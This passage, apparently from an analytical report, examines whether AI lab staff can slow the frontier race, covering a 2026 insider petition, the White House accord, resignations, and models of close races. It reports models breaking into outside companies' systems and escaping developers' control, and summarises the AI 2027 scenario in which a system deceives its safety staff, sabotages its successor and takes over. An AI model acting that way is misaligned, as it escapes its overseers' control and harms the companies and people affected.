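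Some critics wanted the signatories to go further. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought they were still "softpedaling" a danger that many of them believe could destroy civilisation. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that labs need not wait for one another, because the situation had become so dangerous that stopping alone was rational, and one lab's stopping would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz quoted Irving in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and did not quite agree, but he was less confident of the opposite view than he had been two weeks earlier.

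Irving's criticism points to a possible drawback of the petition. When 1,300 insiders announce that no company can realistically slow down alone, they give every company a respectable reason not to try. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training within weeks.

### What followed in Washington and at the labs

The petition was addressed to the US government, whose first response was not encouraging. A week later, the White House and several labs reviewed the government's framework for vetting new models, but the White House declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause.

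In August, Senator Bernie Sanders used the petition's warning about losing control in a letter to Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. He told them to pause AI development or expect the Senate to act, which was much more than the signatories had requested.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside checks and independent board-level oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". The companies also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

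The accord contains little of what the petitioners wanted. It is an agreement between American companies and their own government, and it provides no way to slow anyone down. The promise about hacking looks like a response to the summer's break-ins, and Basu described the whole accord as Washington's answer to a series of safety failures.

Alongside the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments have still made some contact. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and Bessent outlined a wider dialogue in November. These might begin the international effort the petitioners asked for, but neither limits the speed of development.

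The labs did more than the government. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) attributed their summer pauses partly to the growing concern that had led to the petition. But OpenAI cited the break-in and Astra's dangerous abilities in its announcements. On 28 August, a month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

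### Protests aimed at an employer

Staff have had clearer success when they asked for something their own employer could grant. In 2017, the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

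The signatories were about 4% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is close to the estimated share of staff at the three labs who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The protesters at Google were asking for much less. Google had told them that the contract was worth $9 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size, although internal emails anticipated far more later. Ending it was a marginal decision, in the sense that Google could easily bear the cost. (The OpenAI staff who got Altman reinstated in 2023 were also asking for something their board could grant at once, and nearly all of them threatened to leave.)

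The protest changed Google more than it changed the pressures on the company. Other contractors, including Palantir, kept working on Maven, so the Pentagon still got its software. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, a concession its staff had won less than seven years earlier.

In February 2026, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of two rivals, Google and OpenAI, tried to influence this pressure by publishing a letter backing Anthropic. In a passage posted by Reece (2026), they argued that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

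The reasoning is sound, but only up to a point. If each company would refuse as long as the others did, a public statement of everyone's position could be enough to keep them all refusing. But the people who signed could vouch only for themselves. Hours after the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved similar limits. The letter may have made OpenAI's leaders keener to obtain those limits, or at least to publicize them, but it did not prevent the government from replacing Anthropic with OpenAI.

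### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One person can resign alone, so a resignation tests premise 4 as worded. Jacob Coxon, 27, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, signed the July petition and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. His account is much the same as the structural objection, but his evidence was more limited than his conclusion. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its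 competitors, though he worried that it would have to.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’: former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (Huamani, 2026). By 13 September they had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), puts that at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

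Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, as paddo noted, but his published plan was for Anthropic to keep building. Later that month, he told Anderson Cooper that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately, as Soares recounted in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, although he had already threatened the labs with legislation in August.

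The resignation reached an enormous audience, but no decision about training or release clearly followed from it. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Coxon could still have influenced the decision, but nobody has shown this.

Earlier departures had even less visible effect on such decisions. Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Doom and Gloom*. Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had not expected so many people to share the letter.

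The Hugging Face break-in is probably the main reason people listened to Coxon. When Leike resigned, the danger of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes was mostly a forecast. By September 2026, models from both of Coxon's former employers had got into real companies' computers. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) was already calling the incidents "a warning shot to us all".

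Coxon was also unusually credible. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so nobody could easily accuse him of promoting them. Colleagues with more to lose confirmed much of what he said. If the break-in had happened and Coxon had stayed, another insider might well have spoken up, though perhaps later and to a smaller audience.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares. *Vox* then reported on these agreements, and OpenAI released most former staff from them. Kokotajlo's refusal did not slow the development of any model, but it reduced the financial risk of speaking out for people who left later. It may have helped Coxon, who still held OpenAI shares when he criticised the company.

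The most consequential departures were those of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. They changed the pressures by giving OpenAI a strong new competitor. Premise 4 may therefore be least true of the researchers who end up accelerating the race.

### Recruits and the "Race to the Top"

Amodei believes staff can also change the pressures by choosing where to work. In his account, Anthropic can reduce the risk from all AI companies by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its published safety techniques, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so rivals must match them or lose recruits.

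Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some good practice there, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail".

The mechanism is plausible for practices that cost little. Suppose a lab loses six good candidates a year because a rival lets outside evaluators test its models, and each would have been worth $5 million a year more to the lab than the person it hired instead. The lab is losing $30 million a year, so it should copy the practice if that costs $10 million. But it would not accept a long delay that would cost $3 billion, even if it were losing sixty candidates a year.

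Amodei's testimony is weak evidence that this happens often. He has a stake in the story, he asked the recruits to send the message, and he is judging how interested the other companies became. He also refers to the practice only as "X". A named practice, with the dates when candidates mentioned it and rivals adopted it, would be much more convincing.

Other sources offer some support. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique, grants that Anthropic has "probably" made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. The venture firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. That would give OpenAI a reason to pay attention, but the figure doesn't show whether the engineers moved for safety, money or more interesting work.

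Safety policies are the clearest example of one lab following another. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* the following May. Recruits may have helped these policies spread, but governments were also pushing for them. Britain had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised such frameworks at the next summit in Seoul.

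The same labour market can also discourage caution. Many researchers want to work on the most capable model, at the company with the most chips and the fastest-growing shares. If they tell a careful lab that they chose a faster one, they add to race pressure in the same way that Amodei's recruits are supposed to reduce it. Which effect is larger depends on what most candidates care about, and Amodei's account covers only people who chose Anthropic.

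### When loyalty to one lab feeds the race

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is the most direct reply to Amodei from a former insider. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in late summer 2026. He dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December. He no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

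Zarkesh thinks his colleagues sincerely believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. He argues that this belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. He thinks this explains how the company moved from doubting whether to build more capable models at all, to staying near the frontier, and then to pushing towards AI that improves itself.

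The belief then affects how staff see other labs. Anthropic's main reason for pushing ahead is that it does not trust anyone else to lead. That reason weakens as its staff judge OpenAI more charitably, so they have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh found that this applied to him. He found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm, and he did not see how much he had been rationalising until he left.

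Such distrust would be enough to keep labs racing in a stag hunt, where each lab would slow down if it expected the others to. Zarkesh also thinks hostility to OpenAI and China has held back cooperation at home and abroad. This hostility also undermines the Race to the Top, because Anthropic's example will have little influence on labs it has alienated, as EconoTimes reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

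Zarkesh's examples include two occasions when Anthropic seems to have lowered its safety standards, which he attributes to competitive pressure. In the first, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. In the second, it decided to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a company does not store customers' exchanges with its models, but then reversed the decision.

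Amodei has partly anticipated this criticism. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field, which is the problem Zarkesh describes. Coxon similarly described to Mills what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Zarkesh and Coxon had both chosen to leave, so their impressions may not be typical.

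It is harder to tell whether the distrust is mistaken. A lab that slows because it trusts a rival will regret it if the rival was planning to race, and Zarkesh grants that Anthropic has historical reasons to suspect OpenAI. This suspicion has not prevented all cooperation, since leaders from both companies signed the petition and both companies signed the accord. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next model.

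If he is right, even a junior researcher can do something about the pressure, because part of it consists of what people at one lab believe about people at another. After he left, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, and they changed his mind. He urges former colleagues to do the same and hopes that Amodei and Altman will talk more, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Such conversations might correct exaggerated views of a rival, though a few of them will not settle whether that rival can be trusted with superintelligence.

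### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Labs that wanted to slow down together would need to agree on what to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", because labs guard such figures and OpenAI did not know whether anyone would reciprocate. He saw it as a step towards a shared mechanism for pacing.

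A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is always 25%, the loss is about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If *p* rises to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

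Labs could agree, for instance, not to lower their models' loss by more than a set amount each quarter. This limit is attractive because labs can calculate the loss during pretraining, well before anyone outside uses the model.

Zarkesh lists several difficulties. Loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do, which also depends on reinforcement learning, alignment and the filters that block misuse. Any measure will favour some labs over others, and OpenAI may have published this one because it expects to do well under it. Even with outside evaluators, labs would have to trust one another to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Alternatives such as shared tests of capability and alignment are also difficult, because it is getting harder to measure how models fail.

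The labs' published loss figures would also not be directly comparable, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and labs divide text into tokens differently. The labs would need a common set of text that none had trained on, and a measure that did not depend on how each lab divides it.

No public evidence shows that the petition led to OpenAI's disclosure. The petition had asked for technical tools of this kind four months earlier, and Pachocki and Chen, who run OpenAI's research, had both signed it. But they might have published the figures anyway.

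### What would show that staff caused a change

Staff often ask for a change that their employer was already considering, or that an accident would have forced anyway. Nobody can observe what the employer would have done if staff had kept quiet, but some evidence would come close to showing it.

The details of a change can indicate what caused it. Google did what the Maven protesters had asked, and no accident or new law explains the decision. The White House accord, by contrast, deals with audits and hacking, so the break-ins explain its contents better than the petition does.

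Comparing labs could also help. If pressure from staff leads to slowdowns, labs where more people signed the petition should slow more after similar incidents. Anthropic had the largest share of signatories and has since announced the six-week delay, but its chief executive signed as well, so his own views could explain both the signatures and the delay. Meta would make a useful comparison because relatively few of its staff signed, and Sanders wrote that its models had also escaped its control. If Meta tightened its training as much as Anthropic did, the signatures would look less important.

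The best evidence would be internal lab records showing that executives meant to go ahead, heard from their staff and then changed course. Reporting on OpenAI suggests the opposite. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that executives there had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives paused some of the training only after the break-in.

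The warnings may still have been useful. People who had already worked out what was wrong could have helped OpenAI decide quickly which training to stop and what to fix first. Crediting them with that would require evidence that OpenAI responded faster or better than a lab where nobody had given a warning.

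## Whether insiders matter most when labs are nearly level

Some defenders of lab work accept that competition between labs is fierce, and argue that this makes insiders more important. One person's work is unlikely to change which of two labs builds the most powerful system first if they are far apart, but a single week could decide it if they are nearly level. If one lab is much more careful than the other, someone who saved it a week of work may have done a lot of good.

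The claim is that an insider's counterfactual influence on the risk of disaster is greatest when their lab is nearly level with its nearest rival, and smaller when the lab is well ahead or well behind. This could be true even if competitive and investor pressure determines whether a training run or a release is delayed, and the insider never persuades anyone to delay one.

But a lab in a close race has little or no lead to give up for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none at an exact tie. Greenblatt's Plan C needs a company that will use up a lead of several months, so a company without one can't follow it. A close race makes a week of speed more valuable but reduces the influence of anyone arguing for caution.

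### An engineer and an adviser

Suppose Lab A is more careful than Lab B, and the outcome depends only on which of them finishes a very powerful system first. Assume the gap between their finishing dates follows a bell curve around A's expected lead, with a standard deviation of 8 weeks, so the actual gap is within 8 weeks of the expected one about two times in three. If A's expected lead is L weeks, its chance of finishing first is Φ(L/8), where Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. That chance is 50% with no expected lead, 84% with an expected lead of 8 weeks and 98% with one of 16 weeks.

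An engineer at A finds a way to carry out one of the lab's safety measures a week faster, with no loss of safety. If the labs are nearly tied, this raises A's chance of finishing first by about 5 percentage points. If A leads by about 8 weeks, the gain is 3 points. If A leads by about 16 weeks, it is only 0.7 points, because A would almost certainly have finished first anyway. The gain is just as small if A is about 16 weeks behind.

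Finishing first reduces the risk of disaster only if A's system is safer than B's. If A's system carries a 10% risk and B's a 20% risk, the engineer at a tied lab lowers the overall risk by 5% of the 10-point difference, or 0.5 points. If B's system carries a 12% risk, the reduction is only 0.1 points.

An adviser at A instead persuades the executives to spend 10 percentage points more of their lead on safety, say 30% rather than 20%. If the labs are tied, there is no lead to spend, so the adviser achieves nothing. With a 16-week lead, the lab spends another 1.6 weeks on safety. If each of those weeks cuts the risk from A's system by 0.2 points, the adviser reduces it by 0.32 points.

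The table shows how many points of risk each of them removes:

| Difference in risk between labs | A's lead | Engineer | Adviser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 points** | None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **10 points** | 16 weeks | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| **2 points** | None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **2 points** | 16 weeks | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The claim holds only when the labs are more than about 7.4 points apart. At 10 points, the two insiders together remove more risk at a tie than with a 16-week lead. At 2 points, they remove about three times as much with the lead as at a tie.

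Much therefore depends on how much safer one lab is than another, and lab employees disagree about this. Someone who thinks Anthropic is far safer than OpenAI has a strong reason to value speed at Anthropic when the two are close. But Zarkesh warns that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to believe their lab is far safer.

Whether insiders matter most when labs are nearly level also depends on what the insider does. A tie is the best time to work at A for the engineer alone, however small the difference in safety, but for the adviser alone it is no better than being behind.

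### What the example leaves out

Giving up some of its lead makes A more likely to lose to a less careful rival. If the engineer and the adviser both succeed when A is 16 weeks ahead, its lead falls to 15.4 weeks. Allowing for the added chance of losing, the two remove 0.27 points of risk instead of 0.39 when the labs are 10 points apart, and 0.30 instead of 0.33 when the labs are 2 points apart. The claim still holds in only one of the two cases.

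The adviser can even do harm. If A is 10 points safer than the other lab, each extra week it spends on safety adds more risk than it removes unless A is at least about 11 weeks ahead. Careful labs use this argument to justify keeping up, and the arithmetic supports it if they really are that much safer. If they are only 2 points safer, the extra week lowers risk overall at any lead.

The standard deviation matters too. If it were 4 weeks, the engineer's week would add about 10 points to A's chance of finishing first at a tie and almost nothing at a 16-week lead. If it were 20 weeks, the week would add 2 points at a tie and 1.4 at a 16-week lead. In a very unpredictable race, the engineer's influence hardly depends on whether the labs are level.

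In this calculation, an engineer who saved A a week by fixing its data storage would change the odds as much as one who saved it a week through safety work. If the labs were tied in the race and 10 points apart in risk, an engineer who saved B a week would add 0.5 points of risk. The claim is therefore as much a reason to avoid the riskier lab as to join the safer one, and applicants may not be able to tell which lab is safer.

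A safety researcher may also want to publish the faster measure. B could then copy it and save a week too, which would cancel A's advantage. But suppose B had not been using the measure at all, adopted it because the new version was so quick, and cut its system's risk by one point. Since B finishes first half the time when the race is tied, publishing would remove 0.5 points of risk. Keeping the measure secret would remove the same amount when the labs are 10 points apart. When they are 2 points apart, publishing would remove five times as much risk as secrecy.

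### How hard firms compete when they are level

The example also assumes that B works no harder when A speeds up. Economists have studied how rivals respond in patent races, in which firms fund research and the first to make a discovery gets most of the reward.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when such races stay competitive. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has already spent on research. The research loses money at first, and if two firms both kept going until the discovery, each would expect an overall loss. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

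If both continued, the early starter would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile despite a rival. The late starter would still expect a loss at that point and would quit. It can foresee this, so it quits at the beginning. A head start of one day can therefore end the race, even if the late starter would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

The result changes if a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. This could happen if the research has two stages and the follower happens to complete the first one sooner, or if firms learn about their rivals' progress only after a delay, so a follower can overtake before the leader responds. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly even, and followers drop out once one firm is far enough ahead.

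AI labs are much closer to the leapfrogging case, since they overtake one another often and keep their training runs secret. A trailing lab also has less reason to quit than a firm in these models, because it can sell its second-best system while it tries to catch up.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. But in their earlier *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

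Experiments have given mixed results. An experiment also titled *Racing with uncertainty* tested the 1987 model and found only limited support for it. Tied players invested more near the end of the race, but this may have been because players generally invested more as they progressed. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that average effort was highest among tied players, as the theory predicts.

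In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by each industry's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The pattern remained when they used changes in competition caused by government policies such as privatisation and the European single market.

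Their explanation is that tougher competition encourages level firms to innovate but discourages laggards. Suppose two level firms each earn $10 million a year, and either could earn $30 million by pulling ahead, a gain of $20 million. If tougher competition cuts their profits to $2 million each and a leader's to $28 million, the gain rises to $26 million. A laggard might have gained $9 million by catching up, raising its profits from $1 million to $10 million. Under tougher competition, its profits would rise only from nothing to $2 million.

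If labs behave the same way, the claim about insiders looks weaker. Suppose B works harder in response to the engineer's improvement and recovers half of the lost week. The engineer then removes about 0.25 points of risk at a tie instead of 0.5, even with the labs 10 points apart. That is slightly less than the two insiders achieve with a 16-week lead, after allowing for the downside of using that lead. The engineer is also more replaceable in a close race, because executives who badly want to save a week will have other people looking for ways to do it.

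This evidence concerns firms' effort rather than their caution. A lab could respond to a close rival by hiring more engineers without shortening any tests. But an adviser will probably find it harder to persuade executives to give up time when they are trying hardest to gain it.

### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known illustration of a decision that depends on a short lead. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has built a system that does most of the company's AI research. Safety staff find evidence that the system is deceiving them and undermining their work on its successor. A Chinese rival is about two months behind.

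A committee of company and government leaders must decide whether to keep using the system. Some members want to stop, while others say the evidence is inconclusive and a pause would give China the lead. The vote is close, and the scenario has two endings. If the committee keeps using the system after a quick fix, the company's AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. If it slows down, the government gives OpenBrain much of its American competitors' computing power, which helps it stay ahead while researchers build a safer system.

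A two-month lead makes a pause possible but still frightening. If the lead had been a few days, the safety staff could hardly have asked for a serious investigation, and if it had been three years, the committee would have had little reason to refuse one. This suggests that someone arguing for caution may matter most when their lab has a modest lead that its leaders could use to slow down but might not.

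The staff in the scenario also influence the decision by producing evidence, and this influence doesn't depend on saving the lab a week. Without their evidence, the committee would have had nothing to vote on. But *AI 2027* is fiction, and its authors chose both the size of the lead and what would follow from each vote. It shows how such a decision might arise, but it isn't evidence that insiders would influence a real one.

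### How close the leading labs are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169, and Google's best scored 166. This was the closest Google had been to the lead since February.

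Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the next month's issue. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. The two companies' best public models were tied at about 174 by 26 November, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026).

Other measures give slightly different rankings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2 and slightly ahead of one of Google's models. The leader can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that when the model came out, it led on mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering.

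Index points can be converted very roughly into time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months, in early 2026. That is 2 points a month, so Google's 3-point gap in October equaled about six weeks. In the engineer example, saving a week at a lab six weeks behind would raise its chance of finishing first by nearly 4 percentage points. If the race has a finish, then, all three labs are close enough for a week to matter.

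It isn't clear that the race has a finish line. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October, Anthropic led by 5 points in early November, and they were level again before the month ended. None of these changes permanently settled the race. Someone who thinks insiders matter most when labs are nearly level would reply that the important race is to build a system that can improve itself, after which the leader might pull away for good. The week the engineer gained would then matter only if it came before that point and the lab still had that extra week when it got there.

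Public scores can also misstate how far apart the labs are. At 2 points a month, Anthropic's 5-point lead in early November equaled ten or eleven weeks of progress, yet OpenAI released a better model within about a week. OpenAI must have had that model nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out, so its research was much closer to Anthropic's than the public scores suggested. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model. Parekh reads the chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss as showing an improvement from about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.73 for this internal model.

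The error can go the other way. Two labs may look level because they have released similar models, while one has a much better model that it hasn't released. Insiders usually know what their own lab is holding back but not what its rivals are, so even they may be unsure whether the race is close.

For someone choosing a job, the range of leads possible over several years matters more than the lead on any given day. Suppose A is equally likely to be anywhere from 16 weeks behind to 16 weeks ahead. The engineer's week would then raise A's chance of finishing first by 3 points on average. If the labs differ in risk by 10 points, that would remove 0.3 points of risk, compared with at most 0.08 for the adviser. If they differ by 2 points, the engineer would remove 0.06 points and the adviser might do slightly better. Someone who doubts that the labs differ much in safety therefore has little reason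 to base a career on the expectation of a close race.

### How far behind Chinese models are

American labs have a longer lead over Chinese ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable at cybersecurity as the leading closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

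Others describe the gap as much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring scores instead of time. On Epoch's index, 3% of a score of 169 is about 5 points, or two and a half months at the rate of early 2026. A small percentage difference can therefore still be a useful lead. Unreleased models also complicate the comparison. Edwards and Emberson (2026) warned in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that their estimate of the lag was probably too low whenever closed labs were holding back better models.

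A decision to slow down should depend less on today's gap than on how the gap would change. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish China's own chips, researchers and data from what its labs get from the United States through, for example, distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have fewer advances to copy and would catch up more slowly than their current pace suggests, especially if American companies made distillation harder. China would also have to rely more on its own computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that only about 10% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States.

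Anthropic and OpenAI have almost no lead over each other, but together they may be about six months ahead of China. An adviser who persuades one of them to use 10 percentage points more of its lead on caution achieves nothing while the two are tied. If both labs slowed together, 10 points of their 26-week lead would be 2.6 weeks. At 0.2 points of risk a week, that would remove about 0.5 points, as much as the engineer removes at a tie when the labs are 10 points apart. Someone who wants more caution at a tied lab may therefore achieve the most by helping the labs slow down together.

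### Whether level labs can agree more easily

Labs that are nearly level should find it easier to agree on terms, because neither has to give anything up to the other. If two labs are tied and both slow by the same amount, each keeps its 50% chance of finishing first and both face a lower risk of disaster.

A rule that suits both labs is harder to find when they are unequal. Suppose A is 16 weeks ahead, so B has about a 2% chance of finishing first. If both freeze where they are, B's chance stays at 2%. If they instead agree on a maximum level of capability, B can catch up while A waits, and A's chance falls from 98% towards 50%. Either lab might still accept if it feared disaster enough, but one would sacrifice much more than the other. The labs may also see the danger differently, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, where under some conditions the frontrunner wants to pause and the laggard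 wants to race.

On the other hand, labs have more to gain by cheating when they are nearly level. A tied lab that secretly gained a week would raise its chance of finishing first by 5 percentage points, compared with only 0.7 for a lab 16 weeks behind. Inspectors would therefore have to detect much smaller violations when the labs are close. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capabilities, which can make a race safer in their model, also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

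A lab's leaders may also resist an agreement because they think their company must be ahead to influence others. But Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz replied that a company can therefore lead by example from second place or joint first. If so, Anthropic could accept a tie and keep most of its influence on other labs' safety practices, which gives staff who want it to stop pushing for a larger lead a good argument.

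The August slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic are only weak evidence that labs cooperate more easily when they are nearly level, because their security failures that summer would have given them a reason to slow down almost regardless of how far apart they were.
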